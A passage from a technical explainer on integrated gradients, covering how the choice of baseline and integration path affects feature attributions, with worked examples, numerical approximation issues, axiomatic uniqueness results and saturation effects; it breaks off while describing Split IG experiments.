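# Integrated gradients: how the baseline and the integration path shape an attribution

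## What integrated gradients computes and why it needs a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each feature of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence, a score called an attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method. IG compares the input with a reference input called the baseline, such as an all-black image, which usually represents the absence of information. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

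The 2017 paper applied the method to several kinds of network. One graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and its attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. The rims of the lesions had positive scores, meaning that they raised the output, and the interiors had negative ones. Another network sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. Its attributions sensibly linked "how many" to numeric answers, but they also linked "charles" to yes/no questions, which makes little sense. In a network that predicted whether a molecule is active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the output and all other pairs for −3%. Percentages like these are meaningful only if the scores add up to a known total, as IG scores do.

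### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

A network that sorts images into classes ends with one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class c is

y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For example, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Below, x is the input and f is the number to be explained, either the logit or the probability of a single class.

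The gradient of f at x contains one partial derivative per feature, which measures how fast f changes when that feature alone increases slightly. In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the model's coefficients, and people who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. The natural equivalent for a neural network is to multiply the gradient by the input. This can be badly misleading, because the gradient only describes how f behaves very close to x.

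Sundararajan and colleagues show the failure on a network with one variable and one ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

A function of one variable, x, can show the problem with using the gradient alone. Its output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole increase must be due to x because there is no other variable. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero, and any score that multiplies the gradient by another number is also zero.

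Smooth functions have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use 1 − e^(−5x), with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises by about 0.993, but the gradient at the input is only about 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore attribute only about a thirtieth of the change to the feature, even though the feature caused all of it.

### The baseline and the formula

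Measuring a contribution requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline makes this comparison explicit. In the ReLU example, x contributes 1 relative to a baseline of x = 0, 0.5 relative to x = 0.5, and nothing relative to x = 1, where the output has already reached its maximum. All three values are correct, but they measure the change from different starting points.

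For image networks, the 2017 paper used a black image as the baseline. For text, it used all-zero embeddings, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. The paper advises developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself rather than of its change from the baseline. Researchers disagree about whether a black image represents "nothing there".

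With the baseline written x′, the IG score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The network receives the baseline at 0, the input at 1, and an even blend of the two at 0.5. The integral is the average partial derivative for feature i along this line. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values, so the score is an average rate of change multiplied by a distance. Economists already had this formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, which divides the cost of a project among the people who use it.

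In the ReLU example the distance is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where x is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly prints 2 for this value, which would be right only if the gradient were 1 all the way to the input.

### Completeness

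The match between score and rise is no accident of the example. The attributions of IG always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness. To see why, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which this output changes is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

This rate is the directional derivative, the speed at which the output changes as one moves along the path. Each feature supplies one term of it. The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating a rate of change over an interval gives the total change, and therefore

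f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

The last step only swaps the order of the sum and the integral.

Completeness determines the attribution when there is only one feature, but with two features the total must be divided between them. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1.5, 0.5). The output again rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the straight line between them and is flat over the second, so both partial derivatives average 1/2. The first feature scores 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 and the second 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. The total of 1 depends only on the endpoints, but other paths between them can divide it differently.

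Completeness also means that the scores are in the same units as the output. A score of 0.75 means that the feature accounts for 0.75 units of the change in the output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output by the size of the score. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, break this sum down further, into one contribution for every chain of neurons from an input feature to the output. The contributions of all the chains that begin at one pixel add up to that pixel's IG score.

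The derivation needs some care with ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. The 2017 paper assumed only that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Their repaired proof requires that the output never change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which rules out the staircase and holds for common deep networks. It also requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this second condition can fail for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0)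 and input (1, 1). The straight line runs along the crease where the two variables are equal, and the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it, so IG is undefined. For most inputs, the line will cross such creases rather than follow one, and a crossing doesn't affect the integral.

IG can explain either a logit or a softmax probability. Completeness holds for both, but the scores sum to a change in whichever output is chosen, so scores for logits and scores for probabilities cannot be compared directly. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, favour the probability for IG. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from input to input. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability but have very different logit gradients, and their logit attributions would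 differ even though a user who sees only the probabilities could not tell the networks apart. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) instead uses logits because probabilities saturate. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the first class already has a probability of 0.9999, and the gradient of that probability with respect to its logit is only about 0.00009. According to the same 2026 paper, logits are standard in attribution experiments, although the 2017 paper defined IG for outputs between 0 and 1, which fits probabilities.

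### Approximating the integral

For a deep network, software replaces the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

The approximation of the integral in the 2017 paper samples the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps, so the last sample is at the input itself. On the ReLU example with five steps, the samples fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8 instead of 1. Sampling at the start of each step gives 1.2, which is too high. Sampling at the middle of each of four equal steps, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, gives an average of 0.5 and the correct score of 1.

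The midpoints work well here partly by luck, because the corner of the function lies exactly halfway along the line. If the input is 3 instead of 2, only one of the four midpoints lands on the slope, and the score is 0.75. Midpoints do have an advantage on smooth functions. For 1 − e^(−5x), the true value is 0.993; five samples at the ends of the steps give about 0.58, and five midpoints give 0.95. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* notes that the midpoint rule can reach second-order accuracy on smooth functions, meaning its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, and that it needs no more gradient evaluations than the simpler sum.

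Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the scores roughly add up to the change in output and to use more steps if they don't. Their own translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they say is because it is highly nonlinear. Even for a simple function, 20 steps can be too few. With samples at the end of each step, 20 steps leave the score for 1 − e^(−5x) about 12% short, and it takes 50 to get just inside 5%. Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods for PyTorch, now takes 50 steps by default. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page, it places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the samples unevenly to gain accuracy. The library can also return the gap between the summed scores and the change in output. In one Captum example with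 100 steps, the gap is about 0.006 on a total of about 2.

That gap is a good test of the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the sum of all the features' terms. The gap is a weaker test of the individual scores, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Let h be the earlier one-variable ReLU network. For h(x₁) − h(x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the true scores are 1 and −1. Five steps ending at the input give 0.8 and −0.8. These sum to zero, which is the change in output, so the check passes although both scores are 20% too small.

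Error formulas can also miss errors. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate limit on the error when the samples sit at the start of each step. The limit grows with the square of the step length and with how fast the gradient is changing at each sample. For equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the limit. But the derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. In the ReLU example, the gradient is constant on either side of the corner, so the formula predicts no error, although the five-step sum is off by 0.2. An easy safeguard against both problems is to run the calculation again with more steps and check whether the individual scores change.

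### Insertion, deletion and localisation scores

Computing the integral accurately doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and researchers who compare IG with its rivals mostly rely on tests for image classifiers. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most common. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, by setting them to a constant value, and records the probability of the class along the way. The score is the area under that curve. Lower is better, since removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. It uses a blurred image because sharp patches on a plain background can mislead the classifier, to which an oval patch may look like a balloon. Walker and colleagues also report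 two variants of insertion, SIC and AIC, which use a different blur and restore pixels in growing batches. SIC records the probability, and AIC records only whether the classification is correct. All these tests use only the order of the pixels, so doubling every attribution would not change the results, and none of them tests completeness.

A localisation score measures how well high attributions coincide with the object that people have marked in the image. In the pointing game, an image counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the box drawn around the object. Other versions measure the share of the total attribution inside the box, or the overlap between the box and the top-scoring pixels. These scores can penalise a correct attribution, because a classifier may rely on the object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises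 a car partly by the road beneath it, where an attribution that correctly highlights the road would score lower. In the 2017 paper, IG highlighted pixels of the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and a localisation score would count those pixels as errors whether or not the network had used them.

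## Why different paths give different attributions

IG moves every feature from its baseline value to its input value in step, so when one pixel has covered a third of its range, all the others have too. The features could instead move one after another, or some could start earlier than others. Each schedule is a different path from the baseline to the input, and different paths usually give different attributions.

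Write γ(t) for the point that the path has reached at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The score of feature i along the path is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and taking it outside the integral gives the IG formula. An attribution that uses this formula along any path is a path method. The pace along the path makes no difference, because covering a stretch twice as fast doubles γᵢ′ but halves the time. Completeness holds for all path methods, since the chain rule behind it works on any path.

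### The product of two features

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The partial derivative is x₂ for x₁ and x₁ for x₂, so as each feature increases, its score grows at a rate equal to the current value of the other.

If x₁ moves first, x₂ is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ scores 0. Then x₂ moves while x₁ is already 1, so x₂ scores 1, the whole rise in the output. Reversing the order swaps the scores. On the straight line (t, t), each feature scores ∫ t dt = 1/2. On the curve (t, t²), where x₂ lags behind x₁, x₁ scores ∫ t² dt = 1/3 and x₂ scores ∫ t × 2t dt = 2/3.

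| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Curve (t, t²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Lerma and Lucas describe these scores as areas in the unit square. The score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so the two scores always add up to 1.

All four paths are monotone, which means each feature moves only towards its final value. Without that restriction, the scores have no limits. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the square n times and then follows the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 1 from the score of x₂. With n = 500, the scores are 500.5 and −499.5, which still sum to 1.

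### When the path matters

The product is an extreme case, because neither feature has any effect while the other is zero. The opposite extreme is a function that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, f(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ). Its partial derivative for feature i depends only on xᵢ, so every path gives that feature the same score, hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ).

Linear models are of this kind. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features, called the logit, and converts it into a probability. The logit is also of this kind, but the probability is not, because it is a curved function of the logit. The path therefore affects attributions for the probability but not for the logit, even though the model is the same.

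For two features and a smooth f, there is an exact formula for how far two paths disagree. Suppose that both features increase along two monotone paths, and that one path lies above the other, with a larger x₂ at each value of x₁. At a given x₁, the slope ∂f/∂x₁ differs between the paths by the integral of its own rate of change, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, over the vertical gap between them. Adding up these differences over all values of x₁ gives

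A₁(upper path) − A₁(lower path) = ∬ ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁ dx₂,

where the integral covers the area between the paths. By completeness, the score of x₂ differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. This is a case of Green's theorem, which converts an integral around a closed loop into an integral over the area inside. Here the loop runs out along the upper path and back along the lower one.

The mixed second derivative measures interaction, which is how much the effect of one feature changes as the other increases. For the product it is 1 everywhere, so a feature's scores along two paths differ by the area between the paths. The diagonal and the curve (t, t²) enclose an area of 1/6, which is the difference between the scores of 1/2 and 1/3.

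The formula also leads to a cheap check. Over the whole rectangle between baseline and input, the integral equals

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x₂) + f(x′₁, x′₂).

If the mixed derivative has the same sign throughout the rectangle, a feature's scores along any two monotone paths differ by at most the size of that derivative's integral over the rectangle, which can be computed by running the model once at each of the four corners. With more than two features, the difference in a feature's score is a sum of integrals of mixed derivatives, one for each feature it interacts with. This follows from Stokes' theorem.

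Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers divide the input space into pieces, and the output is linear on each piece, so the mixed derivative there is zero. All the interaction occurs at the boundaries, where the gradient jumps. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1.5, 0.5), both partial derivatives are 1 below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0 above it. A path that crosses the line at (a, 1 − a) therefore gives x₁ a score of a and x₂ a score of 1 − a.

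The straight line crosses the boundary at (0.75, 0.25), which is why IG gives those scores. A path that moves x₁ first crosses at (1, 0), so x₁ gets the whole attribution. A path that moves x₂ first crosses at (0.5, 0.5), so the two features share it equally. Only the crossing points matter, because detours within a linear piece don't change the attributions. If the boundary is parallel to an axis, the crossing points don't matter either, because only one feature's slope changes there, and it changes by the same amount everywhere on the boundary. In an image network, however, each first-layer neuron usually takes a weighted sum of many neighbouring pixels, so its boundary is at an angle to all of their axes.

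A smooth approximation connects the two cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, which approaches the ReLU as α grows. The mixed derivative then forms a ridge along each boundary, and the ridge narrows as α increases. They prove that the IG scores of the smoothed network converge to those of the original if almost none of the straight line's length lies on a boundary.

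### Axioms that any fixed path satisfies

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so researchers have looked for further requirements, or axioms, that would determine each feature's share. Sundararajan and colleagues began with two axioms.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The gradient at the input fails this test, as the one-variable ReLU example showed. Monotone path methods pass it because the other features never move, so by completeness the feature that does move receives the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this argument does not hold for non-monotone paths. For example, with f = x₁(1 − x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), a path could raise x₂ to 1, then raise x₁ to 1, then lower x₂ back to 0. On this path x₁ scores 0 and x₂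 scores 1, although only x₁ differs between the endpoints.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. Path methods satisfy it because they use only the gradients of the function. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, don't satisfy it because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. Finite differences don't generally obey the chain rule, so the scores can depend on how the network arranges its computation.

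Two more axioms come from economics. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that f does not depend on. Linearity requires the scores for af + bg to be a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g. If an ensemble averages two networks, each feature's score for the ensemble is the average of its scores for the two networks.

Lundstrom and colleagues conclude from linearity and dummy together that a feature's score can depend on the model only through that feature's own partial derivative. If f and g have the same partial derivative for feature i, then f − g doesn't depend on feature i, so by dummy the feature's score for f − g is zero. By linearity, its scores for f and g are equal.

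For a path chosen in advance, the axioms determine the formula, so only the choice of path remains free. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* proves this by replacing f with a function whose change along the path comes only from feature i and matches feature i's contribution to the change in f at every point. By the dummy axiom, every other feature scores zero, so by completeness feature i receives the entire change, which is the path integral. The proof also assumes that feature i's score depends only on its own contributions along the path, and that such a replacement function exists. The second assumption can fail when the path crosses itself.

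### Symmetry and the straight line

The 2017 paper used symmetry to choose the path. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as with x₁x₂. If two symmetric features share a baseline value and an input value, they should receive the same score. The paper's theorem is that IG is the only path method that always meets this requirement.

If a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the diagonal for a while, so that x₁ is ahead of x₂, one can construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch and behaves like a product there. The feature that is behind then gets the larger attribution, as x₂ does on the curve (t, t²), even though the function is symmetric in the two features. A path can therefore give symmetric features equal attributions for every function only if it keeps their values equal all the way.

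Lerma and Lucas made this argument rigorous and found that it proves less than the 2017 paper stated. It applies only to pairs of features that have equal values at the start of the path and equal values at the end. If two features differ at either endpoint, as two pixels in a photograph usually do, symmetry doesn't restrict how their values change between the endpoints.

Economics offers a natural path that is symmetric but not straight. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) matches methods for sharing costs with rules for rationing a scarce good. Serial cost sharing corresponds to the rule that gives everyone equal amounts until they have what they asked for. As a path from zero, all features rise at the same speed and each stops at its final value. Features with the same final value stay equal, so the method preserves symmetry. But from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the path follows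 the diagonal to (1, 1), and then only x₂ moves. For the function x₁x₂, this path gives 0.5 to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂, whereas IG gives 1.5 to each.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried to fix the theorem with a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires two symmetric features' scores to swap when their values are swapped in both the input and the baseline. But other paths also satisfy this axiom.

### Averaging over the order of the features

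Another way to treat features fairly is to average over paths. The Shapley–Shubik method moves the features one at a time from baseline to input, in every possible order, and averages the scores. For x₁x₂ it averages (0, 1) and (1, 0) to get (1/2, 1/2), the same as IG.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG and Shapley–Shubik differ on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line (t, 3t), x₁ is always the smaller value, so it accounts for all of the change and IG gives (1, 0). If the features move one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the second one moves, so the second gets the full rise of 1. Shapley–Shubik averages the two orders and gives (1/2, 1/2). IG treats x₁ as the bottleneck, while Shapley–Shubik treats both features as equally necessary. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

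A weakness of IG is that its scores can jump after a small change in the input, as they do for the same function. If x₂ stays at 3 and x₁ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the IG scores go from (2.9, 0) to (0, 3), because x₂ replaces x₁ as the smaller feature along the whole line. The Shapley–Shubik scores barely change, from 1.45 each to 1.5 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and max functions can make IG oversensitive to the input in this way. If the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, the IG scores also change at a limited rate.

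The jump also violates demand monotonicity, a condition from economics under which someone who asks for more never pays less. Both Aumann–Shapley (IG) and Shapley–Shubik are scale invariant, meaning that the shares don't depend on the units of measurement. Friedman and Moulin show in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* that, among methods that satisfy linearity and dummy, only averages over orderings combine scale invariance with demand monotonicity. Among the same methods, only Aumann–Shapley combines scale invariance with average cost pricing, under which everyone pays the same price per unit if the cost depends only on the total amount.

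Suppose two users demand 2 and 1 units and the cost function is (x₁ + x₂)³, so the total cost is 27. Under Aumann–Shapley, they pay 18 and 9, which is 9 per unit each. Under Shapley–Shubik, they pay 17 and 10, so the larger user pays 8.5 per unit and the smaller one pays 10. No scale-invariant method can have both of the other properties, so neither method is better in every respect.

For deep networks, IG takes less computation than changing features one at a time. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders in which to change them. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than IG usually needs. Changing pixels one at a time also produces images that mix baseline pixels with real ones, and these may look like nothing in the training data.

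The Shapley value can be applied to a model in several ways, so there is no single Shapley value to compare with IG. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these ways give very different results, and that some give non-zero scores to features the model never uses. They proposed a version that replaces absent features with their baseline values, which is the Shapley–Shubik calculation above.

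### Friedman's theorem and the correction

The 2017 paper also claimed more broadly that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It took this result from economics, where Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that cost-sharing methods of this kind are combinations of path methods.

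Friedman's theorem is about costs and, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, assumes that the function is smooth, starts at zero and never decreases when anyone's demand grows. It also assumes that no one's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and when the output falls, some attributions must be negative for them to add up to the change.

Without those assumptions, the published claim is false. The counterexample is again f = x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0) gives scores of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Every monotone path between these endpoints keeps x₂ at zero and gives both variables a score of 0. The first path's method therefore isn't an average of monotone path methods, the form Friedman's theorem guarantees, even though it satisfies all four axioms.

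The claim might hold if "path methods" included paths that double back, but Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether averages of all such paths cover every method that satisfies the axioms. Even if they do, the result would exclude very little, because paths that circle the square hundreds of times would qualify.

Some writers still repeat the uncorrected claim. Sarpong and Commey write in their 2026 survey that the 2017 axioms single out the straight line. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Friedman's theorem without its condition on decreasing functions.

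### What restores uniqueness

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values. The path that gave (1, −1) violates the axiom because x₁x₂ never falls between (0, 0) and (1, 0).

With the new axiom, a method for smooth models satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The main step of the proof is to add a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, which is possible because a smooth function has bounded slopes on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the added part. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along boundaries.

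This still leaves many methods, including Shapley–Shubik and every method that uses a fixed monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four more theorems, each of which singles out IG by adding a different requirement.

| Extra requirement | What it means | Assumed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and scale invariance | Interchangeable features with equal values score the same, and changing units changes no score | The method uses a single monotone path |
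| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, scores relative to a zero baseline are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If one model responds to feature i at most as strongly as another responds to feature j, the score per unit of change is at most as large | Linearity, dummy, completeness |
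| Shares for products of powers | Features share a product of powers in proportion to their exponents | Scores for Taylor approximations of f converge to the scores for f |

The 2017 argument lacked the assumption of scale invariance, which the theorem on symmetry and scale invariance adds. Scale invariance lets us rescale any problem so that every feature runs from 0 to 1, so the path must always have the same shape. After rescaling, all the features start equal and end equal, and symmetry keeps them equal throughout, so the path is straight. Serial cost sharing is not scale invariant because its path depends on the units. For example, if x₂ is measured in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1) and the path becomes straight.

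The theorem on products of powers shows how IG differs from Shapley values. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total because x₁ accounts for 100 of the product's 101 factors, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half.

The theorem on products of powers covers only functions that equal their Taylor series locally. This excludes ReLU networks, although the softplus result extends IG to them. The theorem on symmetric monotonicity needs either non-decreasing positivity or an adapted form of its main axiom to cover ReLUs.

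They support IG only to the extent that the extra requirements suit the problem. Scale invariance is compelling for a table that mixes temperatures and incomes, but less so for pixels, which already share a scale. Proportionality makes sense when the features are sums of money in a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks less natural for machine learning, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

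Apollo Research gives a different reason for the straight line, which applies to the activations inside a network. These often have no natural axes, so rotating the coordinates shouldn't create attribution where there was none. Suppose one axis points from the baseline to the activation being explained. The other coordinates then have the same value at both ends, so they should score zero. Only a straight path keeps them fixed along the way, so for any other path, some function will give them a non-zero score. The argument is weaker for pixels, because their axes do mean something. A commenter on the post rejected completeness as a requirement, and the reply was that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions.

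### What a path loses when it depends on the model

All of these theorems assume that the path, or the average over paths, depends only on the baseline and the input. An adaptive path also depends on the model, and the main property lost as a result is linearity.

Suppose the path first changes whichever feature has the steeper slope at the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ + x₁, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes at the baseline are 1 and 0, so x₁ changes first and the scores are (1, 1). For g = 2x₂, every path gives (0, 2). Linearity would give f + g the scores (1, 3). But f + g has slopes of 1 and 2 at the baseline, so x₂ changes first and the scores are (2, 2), which means adding g has doubled the score of x₁ even though g doesn't involve x₁.

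Losing linearity matters most for comparisons. With a fixed path, subtracting the scores for "wolf" from the scores for "dog" explains the difference between the two logits. With an adaptive path, each class may have its own path, so the subtraction mixes differences in the model with differences in the path. The scores of an ensemble's members also no longer average to the scores of the ensemble. Someone who explains only one output of one model may never need linearity, but still can't use the uniqueness theorems to justify the choice of path.

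Other properties can still hold. Completeness and dummy hold on any path where the integral is well defined. Sensitivity and non-decreasing positivity hold if the path is monotone. Implementation invariance holds if the rule for choosing the path uses only the model's outputs and gradients, but a rule that uses individual layers can break it. Symmetry depends on whether the rule keeps symmetric features together. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) claims that this is true of its adaptive path, which does not satisfy linearity.

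An adaptive rule can choose from a wide range of attributions. For x₁x₂, monotone paths can produce any split between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and every such split satisfies completeness. A rule that selects paths for cleaner-looking images may therefore shift credit between interacting pixels for reasons unrelated to how the model uses them.

A path doesn't have to come from a fixed formula to preserve linearity, as long as it doesn't depend on the model being explained. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* takes its paths from a separate generative model trained on the data, partly to avoid choosing a path with the same gradients it then integrates. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds factors that represent cause and effect among the features. These factors don't depend on the model being explained, so the method keeps linearity and implementation invariance.

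## What saturated stretches of the straight line do to the result

As the input to an image classifier moves along the straight line from a black or grey baseline to the full image, the output usually changes most early on and then levels off. Most alternatives to the straight line start from this observation. Researchers call it saturation, but they use the word for two situations that affect the attribution scores very differently.

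### A zero gradient and a flat output

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured the effect before their 2017 paper made IG well known. They took thirty photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and raised the brightness of each from zero to full while recording the probability that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to its top class. The curve flattened for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. They defined saturation as an output that flattens near the input "or equivalently" a tiny gradient there. Sarpong and Commey still define it only as a partial derivative near zero.

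The output can be flat along the path even where the gradient is large. This only requires the directional derivative to be near zero. That derivative is a sum of one term per feature, so large positive and negative terms can cancel. A tiny gradient is a stronger condition, because it means the output hardly changes in any direction.

A stretch with zero gradient, like the second half of the line for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), adds nothing to the integral and so doesn't distort the scores. The only drawback is numerical, because samples on that stretch provide no information about the rest of the line. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a ReLU outputs zero along the entire line, so every feature scores zero even though a somewhat different input would switch the ReLU on. The paper calls this a failure of IG, although completeness already requires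 the scores to sum to zero because the output is the same at both ends.

A flat output with a large gradient is more troublesome. Consider

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₂ − 3x₃,

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). On the straight line all three features equal α, so the last two terms cancel and the output is min(1, 4α). It reaches 1 at α = 0.25 and stays there. On the flat stretch the gradient is (0, 3, −3), so x₂ keeps gaining score and x₃ keeps losing it at the same rate. IG gives (1, 3, −3). The two largest scores belong to features that together have no effect on the curve.

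In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) use "saturation" to mean that the output barely changes along the line and the gradient does not point along it. They infer that the path must be changing unimportant features. That inference fails for F, because the path changes the two features with the largest effects, and those effects are opposite.

### Cutting the path where the output levels off

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much of an IG attribution comes from the saturated stretch. Their method, Split IG, looks for the first point on the line, α\*, at which the output passes 90% of its total change:

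f(x′ + α\*(x − x′)) = f(x′) + 0.9 × (f(x) − f(x′)).

Left IG is the integral from 0 to α\*, and Right IG is the integral from α\* to 1. For each feature, the two add up to the IG score. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to 90% of the change in output and the Right IG scores to 10%.

For F, the cut falls at α = 0.225. Left IG is (0.9, 0.675, −0.675) and Right IG is (0.1, 2.325, −2.325). The Right IG scores sum to only 0.1, but their norm (the square root of the sum of the squared scores) is about 2.5 times that of Left IG.

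Miglani and colleagues ran the same comparison on 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers from 2014 and 2015. They explained the logit of the labelled class using 200 steps and an all-zero baseline, which looks grey. They compared the attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional scores and 0 for unrelated ones.

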